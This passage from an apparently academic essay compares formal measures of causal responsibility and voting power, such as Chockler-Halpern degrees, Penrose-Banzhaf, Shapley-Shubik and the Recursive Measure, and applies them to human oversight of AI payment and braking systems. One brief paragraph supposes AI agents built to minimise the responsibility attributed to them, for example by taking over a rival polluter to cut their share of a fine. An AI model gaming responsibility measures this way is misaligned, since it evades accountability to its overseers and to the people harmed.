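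In the either-suffices arrangement, this score is 1/3, somewhat lower than Chockler and Halpern's 1/2, but the two measures can rank cases in opposite orders. With four simultaneous vetoes, 15 coalitions could block the payment, and the reviewer is critical only in the one where the reviewer stands alone, so the score is 1/15, compared with 1/4 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. In the 11–0 vote, a given voter is critical in 252 of the 1,024 winning coalitions, so the score is about 0.25, compared with 1/6. The reviewer is therefore more responsible than the voter by Chockler and Halpern's measure and much less responsible by this one. Five other votes would have to change before the voter became critical, compared with three vetoes for the reviewer, but the voter is critical in far more coalitions. Anyone who calls a human's responsibility for an outcome "low" therefore has to specify which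 measure they mean.

Felsenthal and Machover hesitate over which coalitions to count. If voting "no" is an act, just as voting "yes" is, then coalitions that include people who in fact voted "no" should count too. If "no" is just the absence of action, they should not. Suppose the reviewer vetoes a payment that the automatic check lets through. Counting every possible coalition gives the reviewer 1/3, even though the reviewer alone stopped the payment. Counting only coalitions of those who actually vetoed gives 1. Felsenthal and Machover prefer the narrower count because they think a voter whose vote was in fact critical should never score below one whose vote was not. The wider count breaks this rule in one of their six-voter examples, where a voter who made no difference gets 9/17 and two who did get 5/17 each.

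### Amounts and shares

Braham and van Hees had proposed a degree of causation that starts from the same NESS counts but divides each agent's count by the total for all the agents, so that the scores add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover object to this division. In a three-person committee where everyone votes "yes", it gives each member 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, even though a single member could have stopped the proposal only under unanimity. Their own measure gives each member 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity. For H and A, dividing by the total gives 1/2 each in both arrangements, so like the Shapley value it doesn't distinguish the arrangements.

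They also show that dividing by the total can have perverse results. For example, a proposal needs 11 votes, and one shareholder has 6, another has 5, and five others have 1 each. Everyone votes "yes". The largest shareholder is critical in 33 winning coalitions, the second in 31, and each of the small ones in 1, so the largest shareholder's relative score is 33/69, or about 0.478. If the largest shareholder buys one of the single votes and everyone again votes "yes", that score falls slightly to 17/36, or about 0.472, even though the shareholder has put more votes behind the proposal.

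On the absolute measure, the largest shareholder scores 1 both times, because nothing can pass without that shareholder's votes. Each remaining small shareholder's score rises from 1/33 to 1/17, and the second-largest shareholder's falls from 31/33 to 15/17. The total rises from about 2.09 to 2.12, so the largest shareholder's score is a smaller fraction of it.

A defender of shares could change how they are divided. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility with the Shapley value, and reports that an agent's share does not decrease when its influence increases. In the shareholder example, the buyer's share rises, as it should, from 11/21 (about 0.524) to 8/15 (about 0.533). This resolves the paradox, but the original complaint remains because the Shapley value still does not distinguish the two arrangements.

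Perverse shares would matter more if machines acted on them. The same paper studies agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur against their expected rewards. In one version of Felsenthal and Machover's example, firms dump a toxin in a river. The worst polluter takes over a smaller one, dumps both firms' waste, and then pays a smaller share of the fine. An agent designed to keep its responsibility low would have a reason to do the same.

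Felsenthal and Machover accept that relative scores are useful when an authority has a fixed reward or penalty to distribute, but they object to treating the relative score as the basic one. The situations in which one voter is critical overlap with those in which another is, so they cannot be divided into separate shares of a whole. This is a problem for the idea of a human share of control. A company's figure of "50 per cent human control" could apply either to a reviewer who could have stopped every payment or to one of two people who independently pressed the same button.

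### Bringing about, allowing and taking part

Three separate yes-or-no questions can measure some of what a single number measures badly. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of causal responsibility. *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) builds numerical measures on them, and *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) summarises those measures.

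An agent is actively responsible if its choice guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable. It is passively responsible if the outcome would not have occurred had it alone chosen differently, which is but-for dependence. It is contributively responsible if it belonged to a group whose actions together led to the outcome, and the group could not have achieved the outcome without it. Contributive responsibility is close to the NESS test.

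When H and A both act in the either-suffices arrangement, each is actively responsible, because each one's choice would have secured the outcome whatever the other did. Neither is passively responsible, because neither could have prevented the outcome alone. In the both-needed arrangement, each is passively responsible, because either could have prevented the outcome, but neither is actively responsible, because neither could have secured it alone. Both are contributively responsible in both arrangements. Active and passive responsibility together therefore distinguish the arrangements, and contributive responsibility ensures that someone gets credit in each.

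In their 2026 summary, Mu and Oren say that an actively responsible agent could have acted differently to prevent the outcome. Taken literally, this would mean that the driver whose car was going to stop anyway is not actively responsible. The 2023 planning paper requires only that the outcome does not occur under at least one possible plan. The driver meets that condition because the car would have kept going if neither the driver nor the system had braked.

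Sometimes nobody is actively or passively responsible for an outcome. The planning paper describes a car so heavy that it takes two people to push it. Nobody is actively responsible for moving it, because nobody could do it alone. If three people push, nobody is passively responsible either, because any two would have managed. The paper calls contributive responsibility "complete", meaning that someone always has it if the outcome was avoidable. Everyone's actions together were enough for the outcome, but if it was avoidable, the actions of an empty group were not. So if we remove people from the group one at a time, the remaining actions must at some point stop being enough. The person removed at that point is contributively responsible. If the outcome was inevitable, nobody is responsible in any of the three senses.

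Mu and Oren measure the amount of each kind of responsibility using histories, the possible sequences of states and actions as a system runs. One measure counts the histories with the relevant property, and another adds up their probabilities. A third uses entropy, which here tracks how fast the number of suitable histories grows with time. They introduce it because probabilities become uninformative over long runs. Applied to oversight, their example could be a reviewer who has an even chance of paying attention to any given payment. One rule requires attention every time, and another requires it only once in every hundred payments. Over an endless run the probability of keeping either rule falls to 0, although the second is far easier to keep. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first and about 0.995 for the second.

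They tried the measures on a repeated game in which two players each cooperate with probability 0.75 and defect otherwise, and the measures gave different values. They take this as evidence that the measures are important. The result does show that the choice of measure matters, but it can't show which measure is correct, because the game has no independent standard for how responsible a player was.

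### Avoiding the outcome, or avoiding being its cause

The plain NESS test gives awkward results if one cause can work through another. Suppose the driver does nothing, the gap shrinks, and the emergency brake stops the car. The driver's inaction was enough to set off the brake, and the brake was enough to stop the car, so the test counts the inaction as a cause of the car stopping. Beckers describes a similar case in which one assassin holds fire and another shoots the victim dead. The test counts the first assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of the death, a result Beckers calls absurd.

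His counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS, adds the condition that some alternative choice would not have caused the outcome by the same route or by part of it. The driver who brakes meets this condition, but the driver who does nothing fails it, because braking would also have caused the stop, and by a more direct route. A company therefore cannot use this test to claim that its staff helped to stop a fraud by staying out of the software's way.

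Beckers holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if the agent caused it and believed that another choice would have avoided responsibility. Theories differ over what that other choice must achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to make the outcome less likely, while Braham and van Hees require it to make the agent less likely to have caused the outcome. Suppose two snipers shoot the same person, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so neither is responsible on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, a result Beckers considers unacceptable. Both meet Braham and van Hees's condition, because each could have held fire and so not been a cause of the death.

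Beckers uses both conditions but ranks making the outcome less likely above avoiding being its cause. In his example, a man flips a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode, when it might otherwise not have. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch also gives him the smallest chance of being the cause of the explosion. If avoiding causation were all that mattered, he would have done the right thing. Beckers therefore counts avoiding causation only when it does not raise the probability of the outcome.

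Beckers also defines a degree, which is a weighted sum of how much the agent's choice raised the probability of the outcome (weight u) and how much it raised the probability that the agent caused the outcome (weight w). If H and A both act, and each is certain what the other will do, then H's degree depends on the arrangement. In the either-suffices arrangement, H raises the first probability by 0 and the second by 1, so the degree is w. In the both-needed arrangement, H raises both by 1, so the degree is u + w. The degree for redundant causes is therefore w, the value one places on not being a cause, which Beckers leaves open.

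This proposal changes what the person has control over. The driver could choose whether to be one of the causes of the car stopping, but it would have stopped either way. That is a real choice, and it often matters morally. Most of us would think worse of the second sniper for shooting. Having that choice is less useful to someone overseeing an AI agent. If the agent is going to release a payment anyway, a clerk who declines to release it too avoids being a cause but doesn't stop the payment.

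### Contributing without steering

An obvious objection to the view is that people contribute to many outcomes they do not control. Suppose a company pays no invoice without a reviewer's signature, and one of ten invoices is fraudulent. A reviewer who signs all ten without looking is necessary for every payment, and so has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each. A careful reviewer approves the nine good invoices, scoring 1 for each, and refuses the fraudulent one, scoring 1/2 because the automatic check also refuses it. The careless reviewer averages 1 and the careful reviewer 0.95. On Felsenthal and Machover's measure, the careful reviewer averages about 0.93.

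The contribution view therefore reduces the but-for test's unfairness to the careful reviewer, who scores 0 for the fraudulent invoice under that test, but does not remove it. The contribution view also gives credit to parties with no say in the decisions. Payment systems need electricity, so if the power company could have cut the supply, its decision not to do so is a necessary element of the set of conditions that produced each payment, and the company scores 1 for all of them.

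One reply is that the signer's high score is correct, and looks odd only if one reads it as praise. The signer helped send money to a fraudster and could have refused. Beckers treats responsibility as something that comes before blame and praise, and on that reading a score of 1 means that the person has to answer for the payment. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of responsibility, but not as a measure of control, because the signer was letting payments through and not directing them.

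A more modest reply treats contribution as necessary for control but not sufficient. Someone who contributed nothing to an outcome did not control it on that occasion, which excludes the reviewer whose refusals nobody reads. The power company did contribute, so a further condition is needed to exclude it. The scores also apply only to single events, so they leave out an overseer's readiness to step in on other occasions.

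### What goes into the model

All the contingency-based scores depend on which facts the analyst includes as variables. Suppose the driver brakes first and the system's command arrives a moment later, when the brakes are already fully on. If the model includes only the rule that the car stops when the driver or the system brakes, the driver scores 1/2. The analyst could also add variables for whether each command took effect. The system's command did not, and the analyst may hold that fact fixed while imagining that the driver had not braked. The car then does not stop, and the driver scores 1 because the analyst had to change only the driver's choice.

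A critic might object that this contingency is unreasonable, because a working emergency brake would have taken effect if the driver had not braked. Ruling out the contingency brings the score back to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's scores for the rock-throwing example also go from 1/2 to 1 and back to 1/2. They think that excluding unreasonable settings captures a significant intuition, but they leave it optional.

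The reviewer's score also depends on how many variables the analyst uses to represent the same automatic check. If the check that refused a payment is one variable, the reviewer who also refused it scores 1/2. If the analyst splits the check into three rules, each of which would have blocked the payment, the reviewer scores 1/4, and Felsenthal and Machover's measure falls from 1/3 to 1/15. Counting agents instead of rules would help, but someone would then have to decide whether three rules from three suppliers are one agent or three.

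Even the yes-or-no verdict on causation can change. Beckers shows this for Halpern's revised definition with a case of a prisoner and three gunmen, and a payment system can have the same structure. A manager authorises an AI agent to pay an invoice, but the agent does not pay it and a nightly batch run does. The authorisation plainly played no part. But if the batch run pays only invoices the agent has not tried to pay, the revised definition makes the authorisation part of a cause of the payment. This is because, without the authorisation, an attempt by the agent would have failed and the batch run would have skipped the invoice. Beckers rejects this result, and neither the NESS test nor CNESS produces it.

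Defenders can fairly answer some of this. Whether the system's command took effect is a question of fact that the car's brake log may settle, so the richer model is better because it leaves out less. The difference-making view has a similar problem, since the driver's score there depends on whether one holds fixed the system's inaction or its rule. Chockler and Halpern ask people to judge their definition by its usefulness and by how well it matches their intuitions, and do not claim that it is right. An auditor can also compute the score under several defensible models and report the range. The range would be 1/2 to 1 for the driver who braked first, which is imprecise but excludes 0, and the score would be 0 under every model for the reviewer with a powerless approval.

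Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility is intractable in general, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. An auditor of a large system will therefore work with a small, simplified model of it, and how the auditor simplifies it will affect the calculated degree of responsibility.

The table gives H's result for one occasion when H and A both act, and for one when H gives a powerless approval and the AI agent pays. A's results are the same as H's in the first two cases. Beckers's weights are u for raising the probability of the outcome and w for raising the probability of causing it.

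| Measure | Either-suffices | Both-needed | Powerless approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence, for comparison | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NESS test | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 revision | part of a cause | cause by itself | not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction of winning coalitions in which H is critical | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
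| The same count as a share of the total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Active responsibility | yes | no | no |
| Passive responsibility | no | yes | no |
| Contributive responsibility | yes | yes | no |
| Weighted degree of causing and raising the probability | w | u + w | 0 |

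## The view that control is a power held across possible cases

A permanent member of the UN Security Council keeps its power to block resolutions even in a year when it votes for every one. On the standing-power view, human control over an AI system is likewise what a person could bring about or prevent across all possible combinations of choices, whatever happened in a particular case. A reviewer with a working veto therefore has control over payments even on a day when every invoice is in order. Contribution scores don't capture this because each describes a single event.

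The tools for measuring standing power come from the study of voting. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. Any two members make a majority, so each needs exactly one ally, and all three have the same power even though the largest member has about three times as many votes as the smallest. Measuring someone's power therefore requires checking the possible combinations of votes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reports that analysts of company ownership use the same tools to measure corporate control.

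### Counting the combinations

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the proportion of all possible combinations of choices in which an agent is pivotal. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and it became popular after John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. If n agents have two options each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so

Penrose-Banzhaf score of H = (combinations in which H is pivotal) / 2ⁿ

One human (H) and one AI system (A) can each act or stay idle, which gives four combinations. H is pivotal in the two where A stays idle if either one's action suffices, and in the two where A acts if both are needed. H therefore scores 1/2 in both arrangements, and so does A. A human who decides alone scores 1, and a reviewer whose approval has no effect on the outcome scores 0.

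*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) links this score to freedom of choice. Given what everyone else does, an agent has either two outcomes to choose between or only one, and the agent is decisive exactly when there are two. A score of 1/2 means both outcomes are open to H in half of the possible cases.

H's Penrose-Banzhaf score depends on H's position in the decision procedure, so it is the same for every payment. If the reviewer and the automatic check both refuse a payment, the reviewer's score is still 1/2, although neither refusal was pivotal.

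The Shapley-Shubik index applies the Shapley value to votes. If the agents declare their support one at a time, an agent's score is the proportion of orderings in which that agent's support decides the outcome. H scores 1/2 in both arrangements, the same as H's Shapley share of the blame.

Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1, which makes them appealing as a measure of the human share of control. Penrose-Banzhaf scores usually do not. If three reviewers each hold a veto, each has a Penrose-Banzhaf score of 1/4, and the total is 3/4. Dividing each score by the total gives shares of 1/3, but Napel warns that the results can then no longer be meaningfully interpreted as probabilities.

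*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) argues that the Shapley-Shubik index is better read as the expected value of an agent's vote than as its power. For example, a fraudster who needs approval from all three reviewers, and knows nothing about them, would be willing to offer each one up to a third of the takings. This helps in deciding whom to protect from bribery, but it does not measure how often a reviewer could change the outcome.

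### Preventing and initiating

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives H the same score in two arrangements where H has very different powers. Coleman measured those powers separately. His "power to prevent action" is the fraction of cases in which H could have stopped the action, out of those in which it went ahead. His "power to initiate action" is the fraction in which H could have made the action happen, out of those in which it did not. Felsenthal and Machover use the first formula to score a single vote, treating the people who voted "yes" as the whole electorate.

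In the both-needed arrangement, the action goes ahead only when H and A both act. H could have stopped it in that case, so H's power to prevent is 1. The action fails in the other three combinations, and H could have brought it about only in the one where A acted and H did not, so H's power to initiate is 1/3. In the either-suffices arrangement, H's power to prevent is 1/3 and H's power to initiate is 1.

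| Arrangement | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Penrose-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both-needed | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Napel describes Coleman's measures as inessential rescalings of the Penrose-Banzhaf score. That is fair within a single voting rule, because the rescaling is the same for every voter. The rescaling matters when comparing two rules, because the action goes ahead in 3 combinations under one arrangement and 1 under the other. The Penrose-Banzhaf score is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, so it cannot show which of them is large.

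The distinction is useful for a system that either a human or an automatic monitor can shut down. The human has full power to initiate a shutdown but only 1/3 of the power to prevent one, because the monitor may trigger it anyway. Whether this arrangement is good depends on whether one worries more that the system will fail to stop when it should or that it will stop unnecessarily.

Now suppose that a person decides alone whether to make a payment, and a company then gives an AI check a veto as well. The table shows the person's scores as the company adds further checks, each with a veto of its own. (The Recursive Measure, in the last column, is Abizadeh and Vetta's alternative to the older scores.)

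| Who holds a veto over the payment | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human and one check | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Human and two checks | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Human and three checks | 1 | 1/15 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 19/64 |

The human's power to prevent payments stays at 1 however many checks the company adds, but the human loses the power to get a payment made. A company could therefore say truthfully that its new AI check has left the human's veto intact, even though an employee trying to pay a legitimate supplier can no longer make that decision alone. The Penrose-Banzhaf score halves with each new check, which suggests a general loss of control, but someone who cares only about stopping bad payments has lost nothing.

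### Credit when both refuse

In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Arash Abizadeh objects to measuring power by pivotality at all. In his example, a proposal passes only if Party 1 and at least one of two other parties vote for it. If all three vote against it, none is pivotal, because the other two votes would have defeated it anyway. All three helped to defeat it, yet the Penrose-Banzhaf measure treats such cases as if nobody had exercised any power.

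This is the argument for counting contributions, applied to every possible case instead of the actual one. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, build their measure on it. They score an agent in each combination and then average. The score in a combination follows three rules:

- If the agent is pivotal, the score is 1.
- If the outcome went against the agent's choice, the score is 0.
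- Otherwise, consider each combination that differs from this one by a single supporter of the outcome changing sides, with the outcome staying the same. The score is the average of the agent's scores in those combinations.

The last rule covers overdetermination. If the reviewer and the automatic check both veto a payment, removing either veto leaves the payment blocked. If the reviewer's veto is removed, the payment is blocked against the reviewer's choice, so the reviewer scores 0. If the check's veto is removed, the reviewer is pivotal and scores 1. The average is 1/2.

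| Human | Automatic check | Payment | Is the human pivotal? | Human's recursive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | goes ahead | yes | 1 |
| approves | vetoes | blocked | no | 0 |
| vetoes | approves | blocked | yes | 1 |
| vetoes | vetoes | blocked | no | 1/2 |

The scores add up to 5/2, and dividing by the four combinations gives 5/8. The check also scores 5/8 by the same steps. In the either-suffices arrangement, the overdetermined case is the one where both agents act, and each agent's average is again 5/8.

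In the journal version of their paper, Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) also interpret the score as a random walk. The walk starts from the actual combination, and supporters of the outcome drop out one at a time, at random, for as long as the outcome survives. An agent's score is the probability that the walk reaches a point where the agent is pivotal. In an 11–0 vote, the walk ends when six supporters are left, and a given voter has a 6/11 chance, or about 0.55, of being one of them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for the same voter is 1/6. But the two measures agree when several agents use vetoes at once. With four vetoes, each agent scores 1/4 on both.

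Like the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, the Recursive Measure gives the same total for both arrangements, but its components differ. In the both-needed arrangement, H's 5/8 consists of 1/4 from the case where the action goes ahead and 3/8 from the cases where it does not. In the either-suffices arrangement, these are 3/8 and 1/4. The Penrose-Banzhaf score always splits equally between the two outcomes, because whenever an agent's "yes" is pivotal, the agent's "no" would be pivotal too.

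The reviewer gets 1/2 when both refuse because the reviewer helped to block the payment. The score is therefore open to the objection that contributing to an outcome is not the same as steering it.

### What a veto-holder can expect

One way to choose between these measures is to ask how a measure should treat someone who holds a veto. Abizadeh and Vetta's 2022 paper proposes five postulates about "blockers", agents who can secure one of the two outcomes alone. H is a blocker in both arrangements, since H can stop the action in one and force it through in the other.

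Two of the postulates set a minimum for a blocker's power. Under the weaker one, if n blockers hold all the power between them, each should have at least 1/n of the power that a sole decider would have. The stronger one applies the same minimum to a blocker in any group of n agents that can secure the outcome together, even if some of the others are not blockers. Two more require that when agents merge into a bloc, the bloc should not have more power than its members had in total. The weaker one applies to blocs made up only of blockers, and the stronger one to any bloc with at least one blocker. The fifth requires that adding a new blocker should not change how the other agents' powers compare with each other.

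The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails the first four. It passes with two vetoes, because H and A each score 1/2 and a merged decider scores 1, but it fails with three. Each veto-holder then scores 1/4, below the minimum of 1/3, and merging the three raises their total from 3/4 to 1. With ten vetoes, each scores 1/512, while the minimum is 1/10. A reviewer with nine automatic colleagues would seem to have almost no power, but could still stop any payment.

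The Shapley-Shubik index fails the stronger merger postulate and the postulate on adding a blocker. Suppose a payment needs approval from the manager and at least one of two clerks. The manager scores 2/3 and each clerk 1/6. If the manager takes over one clerk's vote, the manager can decide alone and scores 1, more than their combined 5/6 before. If the company keeps the original rule but adds an AI check with a veto over every payment, the manager's score rises from four times a clerk's to five times. The AI check affects the manager and the clerks in the same way, so it is hard to see why their relative power should change.

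The Recursive Measure satisfies all five postulates, but this counts less in its favour because Abizadeh and Vetta chose the postulates and revised two that Felsenthal and Machover had proposed. Felsenthal and Machover required a blocker to have a minimum share of everyone's total power, and the Recursive Measure fails this. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that this requirement suits the value of a vote better than its power. The other revised postulate concerns the effect of adding a blocker. Felsenthal and Machover applied it to an agent's whole power, while the revised version covers only power over the outcome that the new blocker can stop. The Recursive Measure would fail the original version, because in the example of the manager and the clerks it gives the manager about 2.35 times a clerk's power before the AI check is added and about 2.58 times afterwards.

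Abizadeh and Vetta justify the revision by arguing that a new veto makes payments rarer, which matters more to an agent whose power lies mostly in helping payments go through. In the example, that describes the clerks better than the manager. The reply is sensible, but it assumes that partial credit is a form of power, which the Recursive Measure's critics would dispute.

The minimum-power postulates are the most relevant to human oversight. They express the idea that adding automatic checks should not make a human veto look worthless. Someone who only wants to protect the human's ability to stop things can get the same result from Coleman's power to prevent, which stays at 1 as checks are added.

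### Getting what you want

An agent can get the outcome it wants without having any influence over it. The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano distinguish success, in which the outcome matches the agent's vote, from decisiveness, in which the outcome also depends on that vote. A reviewer who approves a payment that would have gone out anyway is successful but not decisive.

If every combination is equally likely, the two are closely related. Napel gives the formula

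probability of success = 1/2 + 1/2 × (Penrose-Banzhaf score)

In the two-veto arrangement, the reviewer gets the outcome they chose in three of the four combinations, which matches 1/2 + 1/4. A powerless reviewer still gets their chosen outcome half the time by luck.

Without that assumption, success is weak evidence of power. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices without waiting for the reviewer's answer, and the reviewer agrees with its decision on 95 per cent of them. The reviewer is successful 95 per cent of the time but never decisive. Users' reports that an AI system nearly always does what they want are also evidence of success, and do not show whether those users have control.

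The political scientist George Tsebelis studies what happens when a change needs the agreement of several "veto players". According to his absorption rule, adding a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the existing ones has no effect, because the new player never objects to a change that the others all accept.

Suppose a company's monthly spending cap is €80,000, and it can change only if the finance manager and the head of operations both agree. The finance manager would like a cap of €10,000, the head of operations would like €50,000, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own. Someone proposes €40,000. The halfway point between the old cap and the new one is €60,000, and both managers want a cap below that, so both accept. Now give a veto to an AI check that favours €30,000. It also accepts. Whenever both managers' preferred caps are on the same side of the halfway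 point, the AI check's is too, because it lies between them. The AI check would therefore never veto a proposal that both managers accept.

Similarly, the automatic check makes the careful reviewer's veto redundant. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure still gives the reviewer a score of 1/2, because it counts the combination in which the reviewer refuses an invoice that the check has passed, even though their habits mean this never happens.

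As with the supervisor who watches without intervening, the answer depends on what we compare. To decide whether the reviewer's job prevents any fraud, we need to compare the process with and without the reviewer, as Tsebelis does, but to decide whether the reviewer could intervene tomorrow, we need to compare the reviewer's own options.

### Combinations that never happen

The weakest point of these measures is the assumption that every combination is equally likely, which amounts to treating each agent as an independent fair coin. A payment reviewer does not refuse half of all invoices. Nor do human and automatic checks decide independently, since both look at the same invoices and may look for the same faults. (How far their vetoes overlap is a question for experiments and logs.)

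Defenders can say the assumption was never meant as a prediction. Like Felsenthal and Machover, Beisbart (2008) justifies it in *Groups Can Make a Difference* by a lack of information about how people vote. Researchers call the result a priori power, the power an agent has because of the rules alone. Napel thinks it is of little use for predicting a particular decision, but useful for comparing roles and seeing who gains or loses when the rules change.

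The rules also matter for AI systems because an automatic check that refuses every fraudulent invoice this year may miss some after a software update or once a fraudster learns how to fool it. The reviewer's veto, redundant until then, would be the only one that worked. A measure based on this year's log would not count that protection, because the log contains no case in which the reviewer stopped something the check had let through.

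When a company has good data, it can weight each combination by its actual probability. This gives a posteriori power, which for H is the average of the difference-making scores. Unlike the a priori version, it distinguishes the two arrangements, but A's behaviour alone again determines H's score.

The measure can also give everybody a score of zero. Beisbart discusses an example by G. Wilmers in which five people vote by simple majority. Votes of 3–2 never happen, and the other twelve combinations of votes are equally likely. No single voter could ever change the result, so nobody has any power on this measure. Beisbart quotes Moshé Machover's verdict that "it would be absurd to claim that every voter here is powerless".

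### Power that needs partners

Beisbart's solution is to ask how many people a voter would need to join with to change the result. Similarly, someone who cannot afford a house alone may be able to buy it with a friend, and so has some say in what happens to it. Beisbart defines an agent's power of rank 1 as the probability of being pivotal alone. Power of rank 2 is the probability that the agent is not pivotal alone but belongs to a pair that could change the outcome, and so on for larger groups.

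In Wilmers' example, a voter on the losing side of a 4–1 vote needs two of the four winners to change sides, so the smallest group that contains this voter and could reverse the result has three members. For each of the four winners, the smallest such group has two members. After a 5–0 vote, it has three members for every voter. Across the twelve combinations, each voter therefore has a power of 0 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 2 and 1/3 at rank 3.

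These numbers always add up to 1 for each agent, so their sum can't distinguish one agent from another. Beisbart says that one voter has more power overall than another if the first voter's probability of being able to change the outcome is at least as high at every group size, and higher at some. Sometimes neither voter has more power by this test. In one of his examples, a voter with one vote can sometimes change the outcome alone, while a voter with two votes never can but more often needs only one partner.

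Unlike the ordinary score, the ranks for H and A show that two agents who both veto a payment could have let it through together. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, H has a power of 1/2 at rank 1 and 1/2 at rank 2.

The higher ranks assign power even to agents who have no influence on the outcome. If the AI system decides every payment alone, the reviewer and the AI system together can always change the outcome, so the reviewer's power of rank 2 is 1. Beisbart points out that no voter can be powerless at the higher ranks, since anyone can join a group that already contains a pivotal member. The ranks therefore need the same condition that the difference-making view needed when it credited pairs, namely that no member of the group could have changed the outcome without the others.

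The table shows these measures for the three kinds of rubber stamp. Of ten invoices, one is fraudulent, and the automatic check refuses it. The first two columns of scores weight all combinations equally, and the rest use the actual frequencies.

| Reviewer's position | Penrose-Banzhaf, equal likelihood | Recursive Measure, equal likelihood | Probability of being pivotal | Recursive Measure, actual frequencies | Power of rank 2, actual frequencies |
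|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconditional approval | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Redundant veto | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

All the measures except the ranks correctly identify the powerless approval. Only the Recursive Measure with actual frequencies scores the careful reviewer differently from the one who signs everything. The difference is small and comes from the credit it gives the careful reviewer for refusing the fraudulent invoice.

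### When one choice influences another

Actual frequencies also don't show why two agents agree. In the workshop paper *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) consider three people who vote by simple majority. One is an opinion leader, and a second votes the same way as the leader 90 per cent of the time. The third votes independently. Each person is equally likely to vote "yes" or "no".

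On the ordinary measure, the opinion leader is pivotal half the time, because the colleague's vote is held fixed when the leader's changes. Beisbart and Bovens let the colleague respond. Suppose that the colleague copies the leader on 85 per cent of issues, does the opposite on 5 per cent, always votes "yes" on another 5 per cent and always votes "no" on the rest. When the colleague copies, the leader always determines the result. When the colleague does the opposite, the leader's change of mind makes no difference. On the remaining 10 per cent of issues, the leader is pivotal half the time, which adds 0.05 and brings the leader's power to 0.9. Changing the colleague's vote doesn't change the leader's, so the colleague's power stays at 0.5.

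Two vetoes can be unequal in the same way. Suppose the reviewer sees the automatic check's verdict before deciding and always copies it. When both refuse an invoice, the payment would have gone out if the check had approved it, because the reviewer would have approved it too. If only the reviewer had approved it, the check's refusal would still have blocked the payment. Over the ten invoices, the check's power is 1 and the reviewer's is 0.9, although the rules give them identical vetoes.

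This approach requires information about who influences whom, and by how much. Beisbart (2008) saw it as an advantage of his ranks that they needed no causal information, which he thought was often very difficult to obtain. Such information may be easier to obtain for an AI system than for a parliament, because an auditor can show reviewers an altered verdict on a dummy invoice and see whether their decisions change.

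Beisbart and Bovens also distinguish probabilities that express our ignorance, which give only our best estimate of an agent's power, from probabilities that describe how often things really happen, which can give the power itself. A company that assumes equal probabilities because it has never examined its logs has only an estimate, and its score describes the design of the process more than how the process runs.

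Even perfect data would leave out the reviewer's skill. Beisbart borrows the philosopher Peter Morriss's distinction between ability, what someone could do in suitable circumstances, and ableness, which also requires the opportunity. A good swimmer with no pool has the ability to swim a fast hundred metres, but not the ableness. Beisbart can set skill aside because casting a vote takes none, but a reviewer needs skill to refuse the right invoices. A reviewer who cannot recognise a fraud has the same veto, and the same a priori score, as one who can.

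## The view that control means the outcome answers to human reasons

On the reasons view, a person controls an outcome to the extent that the process producing it responds to the relevant human reasons, meaning the considerations for and against the outcome. Whether the outcome could have been otherwise matters less. Suppose two reviewers have the same power to veto an invoice. One refuses it because the bank details look forged, and the other because it is nearly lunchtime. On this view they differ in control, because only the first is responding to a reason that bears on whether the invoice should be paid.

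The view goes back to a case that Frankfurt (1969) used in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* against the widely accepted principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and if he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make Jones do as he wishes, by a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

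Frankfurt argues that one could remove Black without changing what Jones did or why. If a fact plays no part in explaining an act, he sees no reason to give it weight in judging the person. He would excuse people only if the sole reason they acted as they did was that they could not have done otherwise. He adds that a machine programmed to do what Black does would serve just as well, so the case also applies to automatic backups. The driver who slows early for a pedestrian, so that the emergency brake never engages, is in much the same position as Jones.

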